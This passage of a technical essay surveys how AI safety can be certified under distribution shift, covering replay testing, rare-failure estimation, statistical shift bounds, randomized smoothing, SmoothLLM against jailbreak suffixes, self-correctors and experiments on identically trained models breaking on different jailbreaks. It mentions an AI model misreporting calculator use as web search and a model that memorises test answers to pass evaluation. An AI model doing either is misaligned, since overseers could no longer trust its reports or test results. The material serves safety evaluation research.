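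These figures are only sample sizes. The eight suites measure different things: XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The assumption that conditions stay the same is also doubtful for these suites. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

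### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get much closer to deployment conditions by using its own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replacements is the forecast of how often the new model will give bad answers after release. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, far more than Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials.

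OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for "calculator hacking", was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test system and the live one. Williams and colleagues estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even a company with its own traffic logs and servers had trouble keeping conditions the same.

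Replay also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would produce 5,000 failures in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Why testing can't reach one failure in a billion hours

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't support claims such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini argued the same in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

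If failures arrive at a constant rate, the zero-failure bound requires about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing for 95% confidence that the rate is at most one per billion hours. That would take one copy of the system 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel 342 years. Any repair during the test resets the count of failure-free hours to zero.

A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. Suppose a tester initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n passes in a row, the probability that the next n uses will all go well is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. The probability is much lower for a run a thousand times as long. To be more confident, the tester needs good reasons from outside the test to expect a low failure rate.

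Time is less of an obstacle for a chat assistant than for an aircraft, because each test takes seconds and many can run at once. At a thousand queries a second, 3 billion queries take 35 days. Finding 3 billion fresh, realistic requests and judging the answers correctly is harder. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit that a clean result puts on the failure rate doubles. If the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, the test produces 300,000 false alarms, and someone has to check every flagged answer for real failures.

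### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Sampling tests at random is an inefficient way to find rare failures, because nearly every test passes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes random sampling as infeasible for failure probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

Importance sampling reduces the waste by sampling from a source in which failures are more common, then giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If the source makes a harmful answer 100 times as likely as the real model does, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. Angell and colleagues build the source by altering the model's internal activations so that it fails more often. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given request, but they need white-box access. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on failure-prone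 inputs instead, and reports a relative standard error of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It scores each response for severity, keeps the most severe share, generates new prompts near the ones that produced them, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each time, it reaches the worst thousandth of the original distribution in three rounds. Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They warn against reading the results as rates in deployment, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution. The method also works only if failures vary in severity. If an assistant refuses every listed request perfectly until it meets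 one sentence of Gaelic, the search has no rising scores to follow toward that failure.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test inputs

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a recipe, and they estimate the highest elicitation probability among the requests in a much larger deployment.

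The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. It takes the ten highest scores in the test and plots each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. If the points lie close to a straight line, extending the line gives a forecast for rarer requests.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. So even if a test of 1,000 requests produces no recipe, testers can use it to predict that a larger set will include a request that elicits one a tenth of the time.

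Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these trials measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

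*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that the forecast depends on two assumptions. The straight line has to continue beyond the test data, and the test has to include the kinds of input that will be riskiest in deployment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some support for the first assumption. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three known patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line. But a particular model's scores may not follow that pattern, and a test of 1,000 requests may not reach far enough into the tail to show it.

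Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050, and the forecast was still too low by a factor of about 60. The prompts were split at random between the test and the "deployment", so distribution shift did not cause the errors.

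A rare kind of input can cause this error. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised to extract a password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line described only the ordinary prompts. The one-flaw model is the extreme case. Its elicitation probability is zero on every input except one, and a line fitted to those zeros would not predict the failure on that input. Such a forecast can warn a developer of trouble, but it can't serve as a certificate unless the developer has independent grounds for both assumptions.

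Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the highest scores in a larger set of inputs. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. The new inputs they tested were all of the kinds they had trained on, and the training needs scores from sets as large as the deployment it imitates.

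## What can be certified for a stated set of shifts

The zero-failure bound covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. If the tester can also state how far deployment may differ from that distribution, they can use simple arithmetic to extend the bound to every distribution within that limit, without assuming anything about the model. The certified maximum failure rate rises as the set of shifts grows, and reaches 100% for a large enough set.

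Suppose the chat assistant has passed 3,000 independent tests, so its test risk is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

### Two bounds that hold for any model

Let P be the test distribution, Q the deployment distribution and ℓ(x) ∈ [0, 1] the expected loss on input x. The first bound uses the total variation distance TV(P, Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. If French requests rise from 2% in testing to 7% in deployment, and no other set of requests changes by more, the distance is 0.05.

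The difference between the two risks is

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) × ℓ(x)

Only inputs that are more likely in deployment can increase this sum. In the worst case the model fails on all of those inputs and on no others, and the sum equals the extra probability that Q gives them, which is the total variation distance. Therefore

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + TV(P, Q)

For a distance of 0.05, the assistant's certified limit is 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1%. More testing hardly lowers it, because 5% of deployment could consist of requests that never occur in testing, and the assistant could fail on all of them.

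The second bound limits how much more likely any single input can become. If Q(x) is at most B × P(x) for every input, then

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ Q(x) × ℓ(x) ≤ B × Σ P(x) × ℓ(x) = B × E_P[ℓ]

With B = 10 the limit is 1%. With B = 1,000 it is 100%, which is empty, because no model can do worse.

Suppose a customer uses the assistant only for letters to patients, which make up a tenth of the test requests. Each such request is ten times as likely from this customer as in the tests, so B is 10. About 300 of the 3,000 tests were letters to patients, and 300 passes support a limit of about 1% on the failure rate. If the customer's requests instead came from a thousandth of the test mix, B would be 1,000 and only about three of the tests would be relevant. More testing helps here, since 300,000 tests without a failure would bring the limit down to 1%.

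| Shift set | Limit after 3,000 clean tests | Limit after 300,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Total variation distance up to 0.05 | 5.1% | 5.001% |
| No input more than 10 times as likely | 1% | 0.01% |
| No input more than 1,000 times as likely | 100% (empty) | 1% |

Neither bound is always better. For the customer who only writes letters to patients, the total variation distance is 0.9, so the first bound gives a limit of 90.1%, while the second gives 1%. The first bound is better for the forum where word of the Gaelic gap has spread. The dangerous requests rise there from one in 100,000 to one in ten. If the other requests keep their relative proportions, the distance is about 0.1 and the first bound gives 10.1%, just above the true risk of 10%. The second bound gives no useful limit, because the Gaelic requests have become 10,000 times as likely.

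If the shift set contains every distribution, the distance can reach 1 and B is unbounded, so neither bound gives any guarantee. This also follows from the impossibility argument.

### Many known environments from one pool of tests

A developer may know the specific shifts to expect, not just a distance. Suppose it has 1,000 corporate customers and knows what mix of requests each one sends. Wu and colleagues show that if the mixes overlap, the developer can use one pool of tests for all the customers instead of testing the assistant separately on each mix.

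The tester draws every input from a single proposal distribution q and then reweights the losses for each customer. If a request is twice as likely for customer i as it is under q, its loss counts double for that customer. The weighted average estimates the customer's risk because

Σ q(x) × [pᵢ(x)/q(x)] × ℓ(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) × ℓ(x)

where pᵢ is the customer's distribution. This is the same identity that makes importance sampling work for rare failures.

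Reweighting adds noise. If a customer often sends requests that q rarely produces, a few heavily weighted tests dominate the estimate. The χ² divergence measures this mismatch as the average of (pᵢ(x)/q(x) − 1)² when x comes from q, which is zero if the two distributions are the same. The tester looks for the proposal q that minimizes the largest divergence across customers, and this minimum is the χ²-radius, V. A small V means one proposal covers every customer reasonably well.

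Wu and colleagues prove that the tester can estimate all m risks to within ε, with probability 1 − δ that every estimate is that close, using a number of tests on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

The procedure splits the tests into blocks, averages the weighted losses in each block and takes the median of those averages, so a block containing an extremely large weight can't distort the result. If the customers have nothing in common, any procedure needs at least on the order of m/ε² tests.

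An example adapted from one of their proofs shows how much overlap can reduce the number of tests. Suppose requests fall into 40 topics, each customer draws evenly from its own selection of 20, and requests within a topic are alike for everyone. If the proposal draws evenly from all 40 topics, every weight is either 2 or 0, and V is at most 1 however many customers there are. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 212,000 tests are enough to estimate all 1,000 risks to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the customers had no requests in common, the same inequality would give about 53 million tests. With overlap, 350,000 tests would be enough for a million customers.

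The logarithm of m can't be removed in general if the tester wants an estimate for every customer. If an upper limit is enough and no test fails, the second bound needs fewer tests. No request is more than twice as likely for any customer as it is under the proposal, so 3,000 tests without a failure certify a limit of 0.2% for every customer at once.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the tester needs at least about V/ε² samples, provided that inputs the proposal almost never produces are not much more common in any environment. Without this condition, V can overstate the number of samples needed. Suppose 0.1% of a customer's requests come from a region that the proposal reaches once in a billion draws. That region alone raises the χ² divergence to about 1,000, but ignoring it would add at most 0.1 percentage points of error to the tester's estimate of the customer's risk. It is not known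 whether some version of the lower bound holds without the condition.

The total variation bound extends the method to infinite families of environments. The tester finds a finite list of distributions such that every member of the family is within ε/2 of one on the list, and uses the listed distribution's estimate for that member. If each input consists of k independent flips of a coin with unknown bias, the number of tests grows like the square root of k, up to a logarithmic factor, even though the bias can take infinitely many values.

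All of this requires the tester to know the environments, and Wu and colleagues leave partial knowledge to later work. That is demanding for a chat assistant, because nobody can write down the probability of each possible request. A developer can measure how often each customer asks about each topic, but weights based on topics are correct only if the requests within a topic are alike. If one customer's chemistry questions come from schoolchildren and another's from people trying to get round the rules, the calculation still assigns both customers the same risk for chemistry.

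### Worst-case risk within a Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, don't require a list of environments. They bound the risk under every distribution within a chosen Hellinger distance of the test distribution. This distance is

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(P(x) × Q(x)))

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Many earlier certificates of this type required a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, which is hard to compute for large networks. Weber and colleagues' certificate requires only the mean and variance of the model's loss on the test distribution, and a maximum possible loss.

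Their proof is geometric. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the Hellinger distance determines the angle between two such vectors. When every loss is 0 or 1, their formula for the worst error rate within distance ρ simplifies to

worst error rate ≤ sin²(α + β)

where α is the angle for which sin²α equals the test error and β is the angle for which cos β equals 1 − ρ². The formula applies as long as α + β is at most 90 degrees.

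For the assistant, a test error of 0.1% makes α about 1.8 degrees. At ρ = 0.05, β is about 4.1 degrees and the limit is 1.0%. The limit rises to 3.0% at ρ = 0.1, 20% at ρ = 0.3 and 47% at ρ = 0.5. The forum's distance from the test distribution is 0.22, which gives a limit of 11.8%, compared with a true risk of 10%.

These distances are on a different scale from total variation. A Hellinger distance of 0.05 allows at most 0.5% of deployment requests to be of a kind that testing could never produce, while a total variation distance of 0.05 allows up to 5%. A certificate that gives a distance without naming the measure is therefore hard to interpret.

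The largest experiment used EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Weber and colleagues computed certificates that hold with 99% confidence and describe them as the first non-trivial ones at this scale for a shifted distribution. Such certificates can still be weak, because by their formula a classifier that is wrong on 15% of test images could be wrong on up to 26% at ρ = 0.1 and 54% at ρ = 0.3, even before allowing for sampling error.

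Another experiment shows that the bound can be close to the actual error rate. Weber and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. It learned to rely on colour and failed when they swapped the colours. If a tenth of the digits have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance is 0.23 and the formula gives a limit of 10%, which is exactly the error rate of a classifier that uses only colour.

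The gap was wider when the mix of classes changed at random. Across 100,000 such changes to a set of photographs and a set of Yelp reviews, the certificates held, but the actual errors were clearly below the upper limits. Random changes seldom hit the worst case, and the certificate also covers every kind of shift within the distance, including many that a change in the class mix can't produce. A tester who is sure that only the class mix will change doesn't need that extra coverage.

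### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a related idea to certify predictions for individual images. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. Given an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output when random Gaussian noise is added to every pixel.

Suppose an adversary shifts the image x by a small amount δ. The distribution of noisy images given to f then shifts by δ too. The tester chooses the noise, and so knows exactly how far apart the original and shifted distributions are for any δ.

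Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose there are two classes and f returns class A for a share p of the noisy images around x. Among all classifiers that do this, the one that returns A least often around x + δ divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of A there is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The majority still favours A as long as this share is above one half, and so g returns A for every image within the radius

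R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the share of the most common class and p_B is the share of the second most common. Cohen and colleagues prove that one can't certify a larger radius from these shares alone.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows an adversary to change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255, or a single pixel from black to white.

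The tester only needs to query the model. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common class, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit for that class's share, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Certifying a large radius takes many copies even when the model gives every copy the same answer, and a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000.

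They ran this certification on 500 ImageNet images. With the best noise level for each radius, g was both correct and certified on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allowed larger radii but reduced g's accuracy on unaltered images, which was 67% at the noise level used for radius 0.5 and 44% at the level used for radius 3.0.

The certificate applies only to g, and f can still be badly flawed, so a developer who certifies g and then releases f has not certified the released product. For example, suppose f misclassifies exactly one image, x. Noisy copies of x are almost never identical to x, so g classifies x correctly and receives a large radius there. Smoothing avoids the impossibility argument by replacing f with a model whose answers can't depend on f's answer to any single input.

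Releasing g also has drawbacks. When Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per prediction on ImageNet, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and g returned no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

Each certificate also covers only one image and the images near it, so certifying a test set provides no guarantee for other images. A system can compute a certificate for each new image when it arrives, but this guarantees only that nearby images get the same answer, which may be wrong.

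### From pixels to prompts

Language models produce sentences instead of classes, so the radius formula doesn't apply to them directly. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model to classify each response as harmful or not harmful. The formula then applies to these two classes.

Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes an image and a text prompt. Earlier researchers had found that altering the image could make such models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Seferis's team kept the request fixed and added noise to the image. If most responses to the noisy images were harmless, the team could certify that no image change within the radius would make the majority harmful. For one of the requests they plotted, LLaVA's responses were mostly harmful, so they had nothing to certify.

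The calculation required a moderate amount of computation. With 100 noisy images, it took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre graphics processors, but the average radius was about half of what 10,000 images gave. With 1,000 images, the calculation took about 38 seconds.

Seferis and colleagues also prove that the radius is still valid if the judge makes mistakes, provided it is wrong less than half the time. Their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to be wrong about harmful and harmless responses. If the judge instead never flags a harmless response but misses 30% of harmful ones, the model would look safer than it is, and the radius could be too large.

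The certificate doesn't cover changes to the text, which are how most users would attack a chat assistant. A little Gaussian noise can be added to a pixel's brightness, but there is no obvious way to add it to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about tokens, and Seferis and colleagues say that choosing a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" is an open problem.

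SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters instead. It targets jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), in particular those that append a string of characters to a harmful request. It runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority. Its certificate assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string are changed. Under that assumption, the chance that the attack fails on a majority of copies can be calculated by counting.

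Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and didn't drop to zero. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. They estimate k and ε from attack data. In their worked example for Llama 2, six changed characters bring the success rate below 5%, and ten altered copies are enough for the defence to work at least 95% of the time.

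The curve they fitted for this example levels off at a success rate of 1.3%, so on these data no number of changes would justify an ε below that. A more serious limitation is that ε describes only attacks from two known methods. The analysis assumes that attackers don't adapt to the altered copies, but they could look for strings that survive random changes. Cohen and colleagues' radius holds for any classifier and any small enough change to the image, but this guarantee for text prompts holds only if future attacks are about as fragile as the ones in the data.

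### Will deployment stay inside the set?

Every certificate in this section has the form "if deployment stays inside the stated set, the risk is below the limit." Test data can support this conditional statement, but they can't show that deployment will stay inside the set. Suppose two developers run the same 3,000 tests on the same assistant, then one releases it to a hospital and the other releases it on the forum. Their test records may be identical, so no one can tell from the records which deployment will follow, however many tests the developers run.

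Even a sample of deployment inputs may not show whether the shift is within the stated limit. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is difficult in realistic cases and remains largely an open problem. A limit on B is even harder to check. A request that rises from one in ten million to one in ten thousand has become 1,000 times as likely, but a sample of 3,000 requests from each distribution would probably not contain it.

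Ben David and colleagues proved impossibility theorems that make a related objection precise for a learner with only unlabelled examples from deployment. Besides covariate shift, they considered the assumptions that the input distributions are similar and that some classifier available to the learner has low error on both. If either of these two is missing, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining assumptions. This doesn't contradict the total variation bound, because they use a weaker measure of similarity that counts only differences the available classifiers can detect.

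The theorems don't apply directly to a tester, who has a fixed model to evaluate and a judge who can label any input. A tester who could sample inputs from the real deployment could measure the risk there. But before release the tester has no such sample, and so knows less about deployment than the learner in the theorems does. The tester has to assume some connection between the test and deployment distributions, and the justification for that assumption has to come from outside the test.

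One reply is that such an assumption is still much better than an unstated one. A limit on how far the inputs may shift is a claim about users and traffic, which people can investigate without understanding the model. The developer can argue for the limit, for instance by showing that no topic's share of requests has more than doubled for any hospital in five years. The developer can also enforce some limits directly, monitor incoming requests after release, and withdraw the certificate if they change too much.

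Suppose the developer verifies the identity of most users and caps everyone else at 5% of traffic. If the requests from verified users follow the test distribution, the total variation distance is at most 0.05, so the limit of 5.1% holds even if all the unverified users are attackers.

This reply seems right for the hospital. Its requests are fairly predictable, its staff have little reason to attack the assistant, and an occasional bad letter may be tolerable if someone reads it before it goes out. The reply is much less convincing for misuse of a public assistant. The 5.1% is an average over all traffic, so it could hold even if the attackers got a recipe every time they asked. To protect against them, the developer would need a certificate for the attackers' own distribution, which could consist of a single prompt that the tester never tried.

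## When tested inputs are evidence about untested ones

Tests are evidence about an untested prompt only if the model's answers to the tested prompts constrain its answer to that one. People who object that trained models are not arbitrary functions are claiming that such constraints exist. They do exist for some classes of function, and a few dozen tests can certify a model in such a class for every possible shift. It is much less clear that any current AI model belongs to one of these classes.

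### Parity functions

The helpful class that Wu and colleagues describe is the set of parity functions. Each is defined by a set of positions in a string of binary digits, and returns 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd and 0 if it is even.

If the correct function uses positions 1, 2 and 3, and the model uses only positions 1 and 2, they disagree exactly when the third digit is a 1, which happens on half of all inputs. Any two different parity functions also disagree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one position is used by only one of them, and flipping the digit there changes that function's answer but not the other's. The inputs therefore fall into pairs, and the functions agree on exactly one input in each pair. A wrong parity function thus passes 20 random tests with probability 2^−20, about one in a million.

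For inputs of 40 digits, a tester who knew nothing about the model needed about 990 billion queries to keep the chance of certifying a bad model at 5%. A tester who knows that the model is a parity function needs only five queries to stay within the same limit. The certificate covers every distribution because the correct parity function gives the right answer on every input. The tester can also eliminate the chance of error by using 40 chosen queries, each a string with a single 1 in a different position. The model outputs 1 for such a string only if it uses that position, so the 40 outputs identify the function completely.

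All of this depends on knowing the class in advance. If the tester must also consider models that match the correct parity function except on one input, the T/N bound applies again, and the small circuits of Theorem 3.10 can implement such models. More random tests can show that the model differs from a parity function on few inputs, but they can't show that it matches the function on every input.

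### When the developer has already seen the test

The zero-failure bound assumes that the model saw none of the test items in training. Developers can rarely guarantee this for models trained on much of the internet. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what a tester can still learn if the developer had the test items and their correct answers while building the model.

Suppose the tester sees only a model's outputs on the test items, and that two models answer every test item correctly. On all other inputs, one model is always right and the other is always wrong. The tester sees identical outputs, so must give both models the same estimated failure rate. Their true rates differ by the probability that a new input is not among the test items, so the estimate is off by at least half that probability for at least one model.

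The method can therefore work only if use is concentrated on a small number of inputs. If an estimate based on n items has an average error of at most 5 percentage points for every model, then some set of n or fewer inputs must make up at least 90% of use. Talwar calls a distribution "amenable" if finite sets of inputs can cover any share of it short of 100%, a condition that does not depend on the model. He proves that amenability is both necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

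In some uses, the same inputs recur often enough that a tester can cover most of them. Many people ask a transit agency's chatbot what a monthly pass costs, and if the model has memorised the right answer, it answers them correctly. Talwar also cites an analysis of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, in which 1,000 distinct words make up nearly three quarters of the text and 100,000 make up nearly 99%. A tester could therefore evaluate a program that reads English aloud on a moderate number of words.

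Prompts to a chat assistant are more varied. Talwar notes that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks, but each task can contain enormously many prompts. Counting a task as a single input is safe only if the prompts within it are alike, as with the topics in customers' requests. The Gaelic gap also lies among the rare prompts. If 5% of use falls outside the common inputs, the tester's upper limit on the failure rate can't go below 5%, because the model might fail on all of that 5%.

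Even when k inputs cover nearly all use, Talwar's method needs on the order of k/α² samples for an error of α, compared with 1/α² when the test items are fresh. With 1,000 inputs, that is roughly a thousand times as many. The tester can soon see the model's output on every common input, but needs more samples to estimate how common each one is. Talwar proves that the extra samples are unavoidable, because a developer who has the same sample can make the model err on inputs that appear less often in the sample than in actual use.

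### Self-correctors

A tester who can send the model further inputs can do better. Suppose the correct answers follow some parity function, but the tester doesn't know which one and has correct answers only for items that the developer has seen. Talwar shows that it isn't enough to check that the model gets all those items right and behaves like a parity function elsewhere. A model that answers the known items correctly but follows a different parity function on everything else would pass both checks and be wrong on about half of all inputs.

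Self-correctors deal with this problem. A self-corrector computes the output for one input by running the model on several other inputs and combining the results. If the model is f, the self-corrector computes a function g that is close to f and belongs exactly to the chosen class. Talwar credits the idea to Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, who developed it for testing programs.

Parity functions have a simple self-corrector because they are linear. Let x ⊕ r be the string obtained by adding x and r digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Every parity function c satisfies c(x ⊕ r) = c(x) ⊕ c(r). To find the answer for x, the self-corrector draws a random string r and computes

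g(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

If f agrees with c on both queries, the contribution of r cancels and the result is c(x). Because r is a random string, x ⊕ r is also random for any x. So if f errs on 1% of all inputs, the chance that either query hits an error is at most 2%, even if f is wrong on x itself. Repeating this with 11 random strings and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong answer to about 3 in 100 million.

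The tester now computes g on the items with known answers. Memorised answers no longer help the model, because the self-corrector asks about random other strings. For the deceptive model, g is the wrong parity function, and it contradicts about half of the known answers. The tester then compares f with g on fresh inputs, which requires no correct answers. Apart from sampling error,

failure rate of f ≤ failure rate of g on the known items + share of fresh inputs on which f and g differ

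For strings of d digits, the number of known answers required grows roughly in proportion to d. Talwar points out that this makes evaluation efficient even where learning may not be. Computer scientists believe it is computationally hard to find the correct parity function when a small share of the known answers is wrong, but a tester can still evaluate someone else's attempt.

Talwar assumes a fixed distribution and leaves shifts aside, but the linear example also applies to them. If f passes 299 random tests with fresh, correct answers, its failure rate on random strings is below 1% with 95% confidence. With the same confidence, g has at least a 99.999997% chance of answering correctly on every string, and no shift in the inputs can lower that bound. The original f has no such guarantee and may still fail on a string that an attacker knows. As with randomized smoothing, the developer would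 have to release the corrected system rather than the model the tester queried.

This certificate requires no assumption about the model, but it works only for tasks whose correct answers follow a known algebraic rule, and few do. Talwar describes self-correctors for parity functions and some other simple functions of binary strings. Nobody has an equation that relates the right response to one chemistry question to the right responses to two random ones. The nearest practice he mentions for language models is shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which lowered several models' scores significantly. A model that knows the answer should pick it wherever it appears, so shuffling reveals some memorised answers, but it doesn't limit how many errors could remain.

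### An agent that acts on a causal model

An observer might also predict an agent's behaviour from its goal. A system that has always chosen the treatment most likely to cure its patients will presumably try to do the same for new patients. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much this reasoning can establish.

They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, meaning a set of mechanisms that determine each variable from other variables and chance. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume "grounding", meaning that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer knows the agent's goal and has data on the outcomes of every decision, but can't see the causal model.

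The environment then changes through an intervention, which fixes the value of some variable. The observer can rule out a decision if every causal model that fits the data makes some other decision better. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if only one remains.

Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure is in one of two states, and 40% of patients are in state 1, where A works for half of them and B works for all. If the system will treat people who also take a drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in state 1, B looks like the obvious choice.

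But the data come only from patients who were in state 1 without the drug, and nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when the drug puts them in state 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the data perfectly. In one, A would work for 20% of the patients on the drug and B for 80%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An agent with the first model would choose B and an agent with the second would choose A, although the two agents behave identically before the drug is introduced.

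The general rule is easiest to follow when the agent has no other information about the patient. Let z be the state that the intervention imposes. The observer can rule out A in favour of B only if

P_B(z and cure) > P_A(z and cure) + 1 − P_A(z)

where each probability comes from the original environment under the treatment named. The left side assumes that B fails for everyone who wasn't already in state z, and the right side assumes that A cures all of them. In the example, B's success rate in state 1 is 50 points higher than A's. By this formula, more than two thirds of patients would have to be in that state without the drug before an observer could exclude A. If no more than half of them are, even a treatment that always works can't exclude one that never does.

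The formula requires the observer to know what the intervention does. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but the observer doesn't know how it changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data look like. Some information about the new environment can help. Watching the agent in several environments can also help, because fewer causal models fit all the data.

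Weaker assumptions make the agent harder to predict. In the medical example, the data allow causal models in which B is up to 40 percentage points worse than A. If the agent's model may be slightly wrong about the original environment (a total variation distance of up to 0.1), that figure rises to 55 points. If the agent pursues a goal of its own that is also met in at least 90% of the cases where the intended goal is met, it rises to 64 points. If nothing connects the two goals, it rises to 100 points, and the data cannot be used to predict what the agent will do.

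These theorems concern an observer who watches the agent only in the original environment. A black-box tester can often do more, for instance by describing a patient who takes the drug and recording which treatment the system recommends. The limits therefore matter most for conditions that the tester doesn't foresee or can't imitate. For those, even an ideally rational agent with a known goal may remain unpredictable. Bellot and colleagues cite growing evidence that language models contain models of the world, but the theorems assume the stronger properties of grounding and optimal choice.

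### Models that agree in testing and differ elsewhere

Training the same kind of model several times can produce models with equal test scores but different results on stress tests, which examine performance under deliberately changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues described evidence of this in 2020 and called it "underspecification". When it happens, the developer can't tell from the ordinary test scores which of the models will cope with the change. Good test results might be enough to predict a model's behavior on other inputs if training reliably produced one kind of model.

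Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining data recipes. Models that shared a recipe differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and measured how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

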